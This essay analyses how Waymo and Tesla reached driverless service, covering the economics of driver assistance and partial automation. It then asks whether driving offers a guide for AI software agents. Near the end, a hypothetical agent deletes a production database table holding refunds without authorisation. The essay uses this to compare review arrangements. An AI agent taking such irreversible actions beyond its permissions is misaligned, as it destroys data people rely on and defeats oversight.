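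The supervision version fits Waymo's history well, since people watched its cars for about eight years before the first driverless tests. But it would fit almost any company's history, because regulators require supervised testing. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each phase must last at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles. By the 3/*n* formula, even a perfect record over that distance shows only that the car fails less than about once in 17,000 miles, far short of what a driverless car needs. A company therefore needs other evidence that its system is good, although the required testing can catch a bad one.

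Waymo also kept to a narrow domain at every stage, moving from suburban streets to harder cities and then freeways. Its automation is still partial in this sense, even though Waymo skipped the stage in which a customer supervises the car.

Waymo's history is less informative about whether skipping driver assistance saves time. Waymo took eleven years to reach a public driverless service, which seems slow, but Dolgov did not think it could have succeeded in 2015, because the necessary advances in AI and computing had not yet happened. A company that began with driver assistance would have had to wait for the same advances, though it could have sold cars in the meantime.

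## Tesla: from driver assistance to a limited driverless service

Tesla started with driver assistance, which it began selling as Autopilot in October 2015, and first carried the public with no employee in the car in January 2026. In between, its customers supervised billions of miles of automated driving. Krafcik had called it a misconception that a company could keep developing an assistance system until it drove alone. Tesla has now more or less done this, but only in parts of a few cities and after adding staff, equipment and restrictions that its customers' cars don't have.

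### A decade with a driver

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, and it sold the software in advance. A test version that could drive on city streets reached a small group of customers in late 2020. In 2024 Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of the product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is still a Level 2 system.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, tried Tesla's software in March 2024. He had to intervene twice in a 45-minute drive, once to stop the car from running over a plastic lane divider. He also spent more than two hours in driverless Waymo cars and noticed no mistakes. A few rides are weak evidence, but Lee had followed Waymo for years. He judged Tesla's software better than Waymo's in 2018 and worse than Waymo's in late 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. At Waymo's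 pace, Tesla would have needed at most two or three more years to open a driverless service, and it took a little under two.

By October 2025 Tesla's customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD, according to a summary in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That is about 600 times the distance Waymo's cars had covered by 2019, but Tesla still had no driverless service.

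### Removing the monitor

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, in an area of about 20 square miles. The service used about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). That summer, Musk said the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and be available to half the American population by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters story.

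Tesla's service was still partial automation while it had observers on board, but Tesla did not describe it that way. In July 2025, according to Teslarati, the company claimed more than 7,000 "driverless" miles in Austin. By October it claimed a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles, although the fleet was still supervised. By 2026 it was using "unsupervised" for rides with no monitor in the car, so the earlier mileage figures should not be combined with later ones.

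Rides without a monitor began in January 2026. Tesla extended them to Dallas and Houston in April, and to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. The expansion was slower than Tesla had planned. In January it had told investors that it would be in seven new metropolitan areas by the end of June, but its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed Phoenix and Las Vegas as in preparation. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver, as California requires. Paying passengers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis by late July, but only 380,000 of those miles, or 15%, were without a monitor.

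Growth then sped up, by Tesla's own figures. The company announced its millionth driverless mile on September 3 (Teslarati, *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, 2026) and had nearly two million by the end of that month (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, 2026). In a safety report published on October 21, it counted 3.11 million up to mid-October.

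On December 2 Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether these included supervised miles. In early October the fleet was adding roughly half a million driverless miles a week. At that rate, the driverless total would have reached about 6.5 million by December. The remaining miles may come from growth in the weekly rate, which Tesla has said is rising by a double-digit percentage each week. They may also include the two million or more miles its cars drove with monitors on board.

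The number of cars is just as hard to interpret, because Texas's public register of automated vehicles lists the cars a company may operate, not those carrying passengers. Tesla had 42 vehicles on the register in late May 2026. It had 420 in early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and 1,302 on November 10, compared with Waymo's 1,297, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Nationwide, Waymo already had about 3,000 cars in March, and by the end of June it had driven 87 times as many driverless miles as Tesla had by mid-October.

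Of Tesla's 1,302 registered cars in Texas, 573 were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put the first of them into public service in Austin on September 3, and within about a month it had more than 300 there, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). American rules generally require a brake pedal, and a manufacturer can get an exemption for at most 2,500 cars a year. Tesla did not apply for one, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026). Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard, and NHTSA is looking into that certification. If the agency disagrees, Tesla could lose the use of 44% of its registered Texas fleet.

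The production Cybercab also has no steering wheel, so it lacks the fallback that Waymo needed in November, when the company returned to freeway testing with employees at the wheel. Tesla has built some test versions with steering wheels.

### What the crash record can show

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI at Tesla, told analysts that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". He said that any reports were of other vehicles hitting Tesla's stationary cars, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

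By the 3/*n* rule, a record of no notable events in 380,000 miles gives a 95% upper bound of 7.9 events per million miles. Tesla did not define "notable". If it means a crash with a reported injury, the bound is more than twice the human rates that Waymo publishes, which are 3.77 per million miles across its five areas and 3.25 in Austin. At the Austin rate, human drivers would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance, and a 29% chance of having none. So in July the record could not show that Tesla's cars were as safe as human drivers.

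Elluswamy's account of the reports may also have been incomplete. In May, a Tesla robotaxi hit a tree stump in Houston while a remote operator was driving it, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). Tesla may have left this crash out because a person was in control or because a monitor was on board.

The October record is much better evidence. Tesla reported no injuries in its 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). That lowers the upper bound to 0.96 injury crashes per million miles, less than a third of the human rate in Austin.

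There is some doubt about the zero. In September a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders in the car, and one of them said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the summary that Tesla filed with NHTSA. Tesla may not have accepted the rider's claim, or the car may have had a monitor, in which case neither the crash nor the car's miles would count. Even with one injury, the bound is about 1.5 per million, which is still below the human rate of 2.56 without Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes.

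The comparison has a bigger problem, which is that Tesla's cars have had easier driving. Waymo's human rates apply to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives, at all hours. In July Tesla's service in Houston and Miami covered only quieter districts outside the centre, and in September the whole network closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The cars also mostly kept to slow streets. In the 43 robotaxi crash reports that NHTSA had published by the autumn, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). People seldom injure anyone at such speeds either. A fair benchmark would be the human crash rate on the same streets at the same times, which nobody has published. (Dividing the 43 reports by the driverless mileage would be unfair to Tesla, because some of them involve cars with monitors.)

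The record provides almost no evidence about the rate of severe crashes. Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. In 3.11 million miles they would average about 0.7 such crashes, so they would probably have none either.

Tesla's cars also drive on faster roads, but with people at the wheel. Of the eight Cybercab crashes reported by the autumn, four happened in the Austin robotaxi service, all at 5 mph or less and without injury. The other four involved test drivers supervising the system, including a collision at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and two of them caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its descriptions of these four crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault. NHTSA files the crashes under driver assistance, and Tesla leaves them out of its driverless record. That is a reasonable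 way to classify them, but it means the published safety figures come from the easiest part of the task.

### What carried over and what Tesla added

The robotaxis began as modified Model Ys, and they use the same camera-only approach as customers' cars. Tesla tests new software on them first. In September, when customers had version 14, the robotaxis were running an early form of version 15, which will have about ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, according to Teslarati.

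| | Customer's car with FSD (Supervised) | Tesla robotaxi without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who catches errors | The driver | Nobody in the car |
| Where it drives | Any kind of road | Marked zones, mostly slow streets |
| When it drives | Any time | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. (September 2026) |
| If it gets stuck | The driver takes over | A remote operator can drive it |
| Computer | HW3 or newer | Newer than HW3 |

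This continuity is some evidence against Waymo's view that an improved assistance system is a false summit. Tesla kept building on its assistance software, whereas Urmson's argument about choosing the wrong technologies would lead us to expect it to start again. But it did need better software than it was selling. Elluswamy said that overnight service had to wait for another part of version 15, and in October he acknowledged that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

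The most obvious addition is the service zones. Before the Austin launch, Musk had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. FSD works on all kinds of roads with a driver to correct it, but without one, Tesla started with 20 square miles. By December 2, 2026, its Austin zone covered 690 square miles and about 1.56 million residents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). That is about 4.6 times the size of Waymo's area in the city. Tesla's service did not yet include highways.

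Tesla also hired people to do some of the work its customers do for free. Its remote operators can steer and accelerate the car, whereas Waymo's normally only give advice. NHTSA's data include five crashes after a remote operator took over. In August one operator tried to move a Model Y between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV in Dallas, and hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In July 2025 another drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, after the monitor on board failed to get it moving.

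As with Waymo's agents, the important distinction is between operators who only rescue stuck cars and operators who also watch the road to prevent crashes. Most of the public cases look like rescues. But Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders cannot check how much of the driving the operators do.

Other additions have little to do with driving. Tesla had to get permits, train police and firefighters, and start building charging sites for the fleet. A company can sell driver assistance for ten years without learning to do most of this, because owners charge and clean their own cars and deal with the police themselves.

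### The cars that cannot make the step

Tesla's 2016 promise about hardware has failed for many owners, including those whose cars have HW3, the computer it began fitting in 2019. In July 2025 the company said it would bring unsupervised driving to cars with the next computer, HW4, and then see what it could do for older cars. By October 2026 it had told HW3 owners who had bought FSD that their hardware could not support unsupervised driving, and it had announced no clear plan to upgrade them. In 2026 they received "v14 lite", a smaller model that Tesla trained to imitate the newer cars' software and that still requires an attentive driver.

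Tesla's promise to owners of newer cars is narrower than the one it made in 2016. Elluswamy said in October that the first customers' cars could operate without supervision around the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of Tesla's robotaxi network, under its control and inside its zones. An owner could send the car out to earn money in Austin, but would still have to supervise it on a drive to Colorado.

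Tesla still got data and income from the older cars. But a carmaker has to choose a car's computer and cameras years before it knows what driverless operation will require, and it has an incentive to choose cheap ones.

Some suppliers deal with this by sharing only part of the system. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras and chips for driver assistance, sells carmakers a hands-off system that relies mainly on cameras. For driverless vehicles such as Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD van, it adds a second perception system that uses radar and lidar, and it designs each system to work without the other. The assistance product therefore supplies roughly half of the driverless car's perception, and Mobileye never promised that the cheaper cars would become robotaxis. Momenta, a Chinese supplier, shares more. It says it uses data from the assisted cars that carmakers sell to improve its robotaxi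 software, a strategy it describes as walking on two legs. By the end of 2025, neither company had a driverless service close to the size of Waymo's, so their plans are better evidence of what engineers expect driverless cars to reuse from driver assistance than of what works in practice.

### Lee's prediction

In the same 2024 article, Lee attributed Tesla's ability to do without Waymo's zones and remote staff to the driver in every Tesla. He predicted that once Tesla began to remove the drivers, it would "realize that safety requires a Waymo-style incremental rollout". Many Tesla supporters instead saw the zones and remote staff as signs of a brittle technology, and expected Tesla's more general system to overtake Waymo soon.

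He said this would require remote operators for cars that got stuck, technicians to rescue stranded ones, and staff to work with local officials and train emergency services. Tesla would therefore probably expand one metropolitan area at a time.

He was right on the main points. Tesla started in one part of one city with safety monitors on board, removed them after seven months, and then expanded city by city. It has remote operators and trains emergency services. His prediction was not obvious in 2024, since a year later Musk still expected the service to reach half the country within months.

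Tesla's executives now give reasons much like Lee's. Lars Moravy, its head of vehicle engineering, told analysts in July 2026 that regulations differ from city to city. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said Tesla wanted to use a small fleet to sort out "kinks" in the software and operations before deploying a large one.

Lee's broader conclusion, that Tesla had not found a better way to bring driverless cars to market, is harder to judge. He doubted that a large neural network with enough data would necessarily become accurate enough, and expected human backup to be essential for at least the next few years. Tesla still has human backup, but it has taken the person out of the car without adding lidar, which many experts thought it could not do safely. If it could add thousands of cars in a new city within weeks, its rollout would still be gradual but would no longer look much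 like Waymo's. Elluswamy claims to see a clear path to millions of vehicles "in the coming months", but given Tesla's record with dates, it makes more sense to judge that claim by how many cars the company deploys.

### Did selling driver assistance save time?

Tesla took a little over ten years to get from Autopilot to rides without a safety monitor. Waymo took about eleven from the start of Google's project to a public driverless service. These times are too close, and the companies too different, to show whether starting with driver assistance is faster. Tesla started six years later and could use better AI, but it made the problem harder by using only cameras. Waymo reached driverless service more than five years before Tesla, which is a poor result for Tesla given its large fleet, but doesn't prove that the fleet was useless.

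Tesla's driverless service has grown faster since its launch than Waymo's did. Tesla reported more than three million driverless miles in roughly its first ten months, whereas Waymo took until 2023, about three years after it opened in Chandler, to reach seven million. Some of Tesla's speed may come from ten years of improving driver assistance. But Tesla also builds its own cars, and it launched after Waymo had spent years showing regulators and passengers what a driverless taxi was. A carmaker that had never sold driver assistance would have had both advantages.

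The assistance route would have a clearer benefit if Tesla could add customers' cars to its network. If newer Teslas join in 2027, the company will be able to enlarge its fleet with cars that other people have already paid for, which Waymo cannot do. Musk proposed this in his 2016 master plan, but no customer's car has yet carried a passenger on its own.

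## When partial automation pays for the next step and when it is the end point

Driver assistance can help a company reach full automation even if its engineers learn nothing from it. It brings in revenue while the company is spending on driverless cars but not yet earning from them, and US law lets carmakers sell it without prior approval. A company that could not otherwise survive those years would need a partial product even if full automation did not technically require one.

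### Two ways to pay for the wait

Tesla had 1.28 million active FSD customers at the end of March 2026 and 1.74 million at the end of September, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认特斯拉 FSD 在华无领先优势，正积极争取监管审批加速落地* (2026). News reports often call them subscribers, but the count includes everyone who bought the software outright, some of them years ago. Multiplying 1.28 million by the American price of $99 a month therefore gives a far too high estimate of subscription revenue, $1.5 billion a year. סרוגים's *לאחר העדכון החדש* (2026) puts the annual rate in the quarter ending in March at over half a billion dollars.

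By the end of June, 45% of Tesla's 1.48 million Full Self-Driving customers were paying monthly. Stumpf calculated in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* that their subscriptions bring in about $791 million a year. By September, more than half of customers were paying monthly, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). That is at least 870,000 subscribers, who would bring in roughly $1 billion a year if they all paid the American price.

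This is a lot of money for Tesla, whose net profit in the third quarter was $787 million, or about $3.1 billion a year. The software may also help sell cars. Musk says people are buying FSD "with a car attached", and over 75% of Tesla's North American deliveries in the third quarter came with it, up from 55% in the second. But Stumpf points out that new Teslas no longer include lane-centring, which is standard on a basic Toyota Camry, so some buyers may be paying $99 a month for a feature that used to be free.

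Waymo has relied on investors instead. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). The $16 billion equals about 15 years of Tesla's current subscription income. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, was to supply $13 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). In October Waymo also borrowed for the first time. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reported a $5 billion loan at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and that margin alone costs over $260 million a year. Waymo's fares could not cover spending on this scale. If a ride brings in $20, which is a guess, 400,000 rides a week bring in about $420 million a year before costs.

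Waymo therefore did not need income from driver assistance, but it had the backing of one of the world's richest companies. Investors still seem willing to fund going straight to full automation. In early December, three weeks after California barred Waymo from its freeways, Reuters' *Waymo serait en pourparlers pour une cession d'actions à ses salariés* relayed a report of talks about a share sale that would value the company at about $140 billion.

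### When the backers gave up

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, closed in October 2022, five months after it began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin. Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. The company moved its spending to driver assistance, and in 2023 it set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, to work on hands-free driving for Ford customers. Latitude started with about 550 people, most of them from Argo.

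General Motors made a similar decision about Cruise, whose permits California had suspended after the 2023 accident. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, merge Cruise's engineers with its own and concentrate on driver assistance (GM, 2024). It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016 (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*). GM's hands-free system, Super Cruise, was available on more than 20 models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it.

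At both companies, engineers moved from driverless cars to driver assistance, the reverse of what most people expect. GM still described assistance as being "on a path to fully autonomous personal vehicles", so it saw the change as a different route to the same goal. The closures show that a company that goes straight to driverless cars has little to sell if its backers lose patience. They don't show that the approach was bad engineering, since Waymo took it too, with a more patient parent company.

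Income from driver assistance might have helped GM pay for Cruise, which cost it roughly $1.2 billion a year on average, not much more than Tesla now earns from FSD subscriptions. But Tesla reached that income only in 2026, about ten years after it began selling the software and after it had launched its own driverless service. For most of that time, Tesla paid for development by selling cars and shares, which a carmaker without a driver-assistance product could also have done.

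### Who answers for a crash

The law treats the levels very differently. This table simplifies the rules, which vary from place to place.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the driving | The customer | The customer may look away while the system drives, but must take over when it asks | The company, since nobody in the car is driving |
| Who usually pays for a crash | The driver's insurer, and the carmaker if a defect contributed | The car's insurer, which may try to recover the money from the carmaker | The company and its insurer |
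| Permission needed in California | None for the feature itself | A deployment permit | Permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy, and another to charge fares |

A carmaker can share the blame with the driver for a crash at Level 2. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had looked down for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. If such verdicts become common, selling driver assistance will become financially riskier.

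Regulators have more power over a driverless service than over a driver-assistance system. The November order against Waymo restricted its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo lost access to California's freeways over incidents that injured nobody, whereas Tesla went on selling Autopilot, with a software update, after 14 people had died in the frontal crashes that NHTSA examined. California can restrict Waymo's permits at once, but Tesla has no comparable permit for Autopilot, so the difference in treatment doesn't mean that Waymo's cars are more dangerous.

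In other countries, even Level 2 systems need approval, so the legal advantage of starting with driver assistance is partly specific to the United States. By mid-October, nine European Union countries had approved the supervised version of FSD, but China had still not fully approved it, according to IT之家.

The same rules discourage a carmaker from moving beyond a partial product. Suppose it has a million customers who each drive 14,000 miles a year and pay $1,188 a year for a supervised system. If it removes the supervision and the cars are as safe as Waymo's, they will still be in about 9,400 injury crashes a year. Other drivers will cause many of these, but the carmaker will have to defend itself in cases that its customers and their insurers used to mainly handle. It also loses the easiest defence, that the driver should have been watching. A robotaxi company accepts this because it has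 no other product, but a carmaker can keep collecting subscriptions. Musk's pay package rewards both approaches, with targets of 10 million FSD subscriptions and a million robotaxis in service.

### Level 3 as the missing rung

Carmakers have been able to sell Level 3 automation for more than five years, but it is still uncommon, which suggests that partial automation does not develop smoothly into full automation.

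Honda was first, in March 2021. Its Traffic Jam Pilot drove the Legend saloon in congestion on Japanese expressways, at up to 50 km/h (31 mph), while the driver could watch television on the car's screen. Honda made only 100 of these cars, all for lease, and stopped building the Legend about a year later.

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 as an option on its S-Class and EQS saloons. The system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) and gave the driver ten seconds to take over before it stopped the car. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h (59 mph), provided the car stayed in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. In California and Nevada, Drive Pilot worked only on certain freeways, at up to 40 mph, by day, in clear weather and with traffic ahead.

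American customers paid $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot, about twice what Tesla charges for a system that will drive on almost any road. Unlike Tesla's customers, they were allowed to look away in slow traffic. Drive Pilot also cost more to build, because Mercedes had to fit lidar and backup steering, brakes and power supplies. A Level 3 car thus needs much of the expensive equipment of a driverless car, but it still needs a licensed, awake person in the driver's seat.

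In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs, and shifted its focus to a Level 2 system that also works in cities. The company has not ruled out releasing a better version later, and both General Motors and Ford have announced "eyes-off" systems for 2028. Level 3 may find a market, since a system that covered a whole motorway journey at normal speed would be worth far more than one for traffic jams. But so far Waymo, Cruise and Tesla have all put driverless taxis on American roads without selling a Level 3 car first.

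### A model in which partial automation wins

Carmakers may have good economic reasons to stop at Level 2, and so may firms in other industries. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a phase on the way to full automation, because further gains in accuracy get more and more expensive. A firm that keeps improving its system eventually reaches a point where the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves.

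Let *W* be what a firm pays people to do a task, δ the share of the work that AI could in principle take over, *r* the fraction of that share it actually takes over, and κ the cost of building and running a system accurate enough to do so. The firm's total cost is then

(1 − δ*r*)*W* + κ

The exposed work is fully automated when *r* = 1. To estimate *r*, Li and colleagues compare how much uncertainty about the right answer the AI removes with how much a worker normally removes. For example, software might cut a radiologist's long list of possible diagnoses to three and leave her to choose. Li and colleagues assume that her working time shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty removed.

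The cost curve comes from the scaling laws that link a model's error to data and computation. Suppose, as an illustration, that error falls as computation to the power −0.25. Cutting the error tenfold then takes 10^(1/0.25) = 10⁴, or 10,000, times the computation. The next tenfold cut takes another factor of 10,000, making 100 million in all. A cost that rises at an increasing rate like this is called convex. Dolgov's rule that each nine takes ten times more corresponds to a power of −1, so the cost rises much more slowly.

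To fit their own curve, the researchers trained image-recognition models of four sizes on varying amounts of data. On a task with two possible answers, a small set-up replaced 80.4% of the labour. A larger one, with about a hundred times the training computation and four times the data, replaced 91.1%. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raised the share from 35.1% to 75.1%. For the two-answer task, the small set-up is therefore good value, but the larger one is not worth the extra cost unless the wage bill is very large.

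They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. If each firm has to build its own system, it pays to automate only 10.8% of this work, measured by wages: 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation.

The result reverses when firms share a system. If one system serves everyone in the economy who does the same task, full automation is cheapest for 95.8% of those wages, and partial automation for only about 4%. The fixed cost of high accuracy hardly matters once millions of users split it. Some difficult tasks remain only partly automated even when a whole industry shares a system. Zoologists who have to tell some 260 kinds of animal apart still do much of the work themselves, while baggage screening, which mostly involves a few simple categories, becomes almost fully automated.

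The paper's main conclusion therefore depends heavily on each firm building its own system. That is plausible for a factory with an unusual product, but not for driving, where one company can put the same software in every car. The model also assumes that wages and prices are fixed and that human and machine work are interchangeable, and it leaves out any benefit from being more accurate than a person. Treating the two kinds of work as interchangeable ignores the problems that arise when people supervise machines. A worker who handles the hard 10% of cases has to recognise them, stay alert and keep up her skills, which makes partial automation more expensive than the model implies.

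### What the last person costs

The assumption that labour falls in proportion to gains in accuracy fits driving particularly badly. A Level 2 taxi that makes one mistake a month needs a driver for as many hours as one that makes a mistake every mile. In the formula, *r* therefore stays at zero through years of improvement, then jumps almost to one when the taxi no longer needs a driver.

Assuming a taxi works 16 hours a day and its drivers earn $20 an hour, their wages come to about $117,000 a year, nearly a hundred times what a Tesla owner pays for supervised driving. Waymo still needs some human labour. It has about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars rather than a driver in each, besides the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars. A company without drivers can also expand as fast as it can build cars and get permission, because it doesn't have to recruit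 and train a driver for each new car.

This explains why investors will fund the expensive final improvements in reliability for robotaxis even though Mercedes could not make traffic-jam driving profitable. It also limits where the argument from convex costs applies. When the whole process has to wait for a person, as may happen in parts of AI research, the final improvement can be worth more than all the earlier ones combined. When people can divide the work and leave the easy cases to a machine, as in the radiologist's office, each improvement saves some labour, and the final one may not bring a jump in value.

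Private cars fall in between. Their owners don't pay themselves a wage, so the carmaker can charge only for the time and trouble that automation saves them. That may be worth a great deal to a commuter, and more to someone who cannot drive, but much less to someone who enjoys driving and has a short trip to work.

Airliners show that partial automation can last for decades. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in 1914, and in 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic landing with paying passengers. Automation removed the navigator, radio operator and flight engineer from the cockpit, but airlines still fly with two pilots. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that, with current cockpits, it could not show that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two.

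Removing the pilots would save an airline little on each ticket. If two pilots together cost $600 an hour, a flight with 150 passengers spends $4 an hour per passenger on them, whereas one or two passengers cover a taxi driver's whole wage. Removing the pilots would also risk hundreds of lives at once in a vehicle that cannot pull over. Pilots also supervise automation much better than car owners do, because they train regularly in simulators, practise for failures and check each other. An industry in this position can stay with partial automation for generations, even when the machine can already do most of the flying.

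## Where driving is and is not a guide to software

Airlines still fly with two pilots while Waymo's taxis have no driver, so the history of one kind of vehicle is a poor guide even to another kind. Some writers on AI agents nevertheless treat cars as a precedent for software. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) says that fully autonomous agents cannot arrive "in a single leap" and must follow a path like that of driverless cars. In the paper's account, cruise control and lane keeping grew into automatic parking and motorway lane changes, engineers found the rare cases along the way, drivers learned when to rely on the system, and only this gradual process brought the industry close to Levels 4 and 5.

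They propose four stages for agents. An agent first advises people, then shares the work with them, then works alone within limits while people review the results, and finally works independently under policies that people set. They warn that skipping stages could destroy confidence and set the technology back, which was also Zuby's worry about cars.

But driverless cars did not arrive that way. Waymo dropped its assistance product after a short trial and opened a driverless service more than five years before Tesla, which followed a path closer to the one Cheng and colleagues describe. NHTSA's crash files also show that drivers did not reliably learn when to take over. Cheng and colleagues are more convincing when they say that self-driving systems went through years of supervised testing, as Waymo's did. But that supports the version of the claim about supervision, while their stages for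 agents are mostly about how customers will use them.

They also mix two claims, that autonomy can develop only in stages and that it should develop that way. One counterexample refutes the first claim but is much weaker evidence against the second, because a company can reach its goal by a route that was too risky to take.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes only the "should" claim, that teams of people and agents should come before autonomous agents. It gives three reasons: language models state plausible falsehoods, people's instructions are often too vague to act on without asking, and the law does not make clear who is responsible for an autonomous agent's mistakes. Better models could remove the first two reasons. On the third, the paper suggests that the human operator can often be held responsible. That simplifies the law, but Autopilot's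 crashes show that people can be responsible for an error without being able to catch it.

### Seven differences between the two fields

Whether the lesson from cars applies to software depends on what the software does and where it runs.

| Feature | Driving | Software | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Injury or death, which nobody can undo | Often small and reversible, but not after a data leak | Weakens the supervision version where people can undo errors |
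| Time to intervene | Seconds | Hours or days, if the work waits for review | Strengthens the speed version, because a supervised product is less dangerous |
| Testing before use | Simulators have to imitate people and weather | The program itself can run on a copy | Weakens the supervision version |
| Retrying a task | Rarely possible | Usually possible, if something detects the failure | Weakens the supervision version |
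| Fencing the domain | Hard on public roads | Easier, with separate machines and limited permissions | Weakens the product version, because full automation can start small |
| Correction data | The carmaker collects it from customers' cars | The agent's developer or its customer may control it | Strengthens the speed version for a developer that can use it |
| Range of tasks | A driving model only drives | One model can chat, suggest code and act alone | Weakens the product version, because the ability can come from other work |

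Reviewers have extra time to intervene only if the work waits for them. An agent that runs ten commands a minute gives a person watching it about six seconds for each, which is hardly more than a driver gets.

Retrying helps more than it may seem to, because an agent that often fails can still be useful. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. Three attempts then produce at least one success 97.3% of the time. But something has to recognise the success. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right, and *q* the probability that the check accepts a wrong one. If the check always accepts correct work and the agent keeps trying until something passes, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

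(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.1, this is 4.1%, however many attempts the agent makes. If *q* falls to 0.01, it is 0.4%. A better check can therefore add a nine of reliability without any improvement in the agent. Driving through a busy junction offers no close equivalent. But tests, like Tesla's triggers, find only what somebody thought to look for.

AI developers can also learn more from corrections in software than in driving. When a programmer rewrites an agent's code, engineers can run both versions and compare them. But a business may not let the agent's developer train on its private code, and the developer can also get corrections by paying its own programmers, much as Waymo paid safety drivers.

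Urmson's argument about choosing the wrong technologies is weaker for software, because the same general model can serve as a coding assistant or, with different permissions, as an autonomous coding agent. When that model runs in a data centre, the developer can replace it for every customer at once, whereas Tesla has to deal with the old computers in its customers' cars.

### One agent, two jobs

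Suppose a company needs an agent to speed up its slow online shop. In the first arrangement, the agent changes 200 lines in a copy of the code and runs the tests. A programmer reads the change the next morning. The company then releases it to 1% of customers, watches for failed orders and restores the old version if anything goes wrong.

In the second arrangement, the same agent has a password for the live database. It finds a large table that looks unused and deletes it to free up space. The table holds last month's refunds. An engineer is watching the agent's commands on her screen, but the delete command looks like the forty before it and takes effect immediately. She is in much the same position as a driver using Autopilot. If the company has no recent backup, nobody can undo the mistake.

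A made-up example illustrates how much the arrangement can matter. Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake in one job out of 50. On the first route, the tests catch 80% of these, the reviewer catches 70% of the rest, and the limited release exposes 90% of those still left before they reach most customers. About one job in 8,300 then does widespread harm. On the second route, the engineer stops half the mistakes, so one job in 100 does harm.

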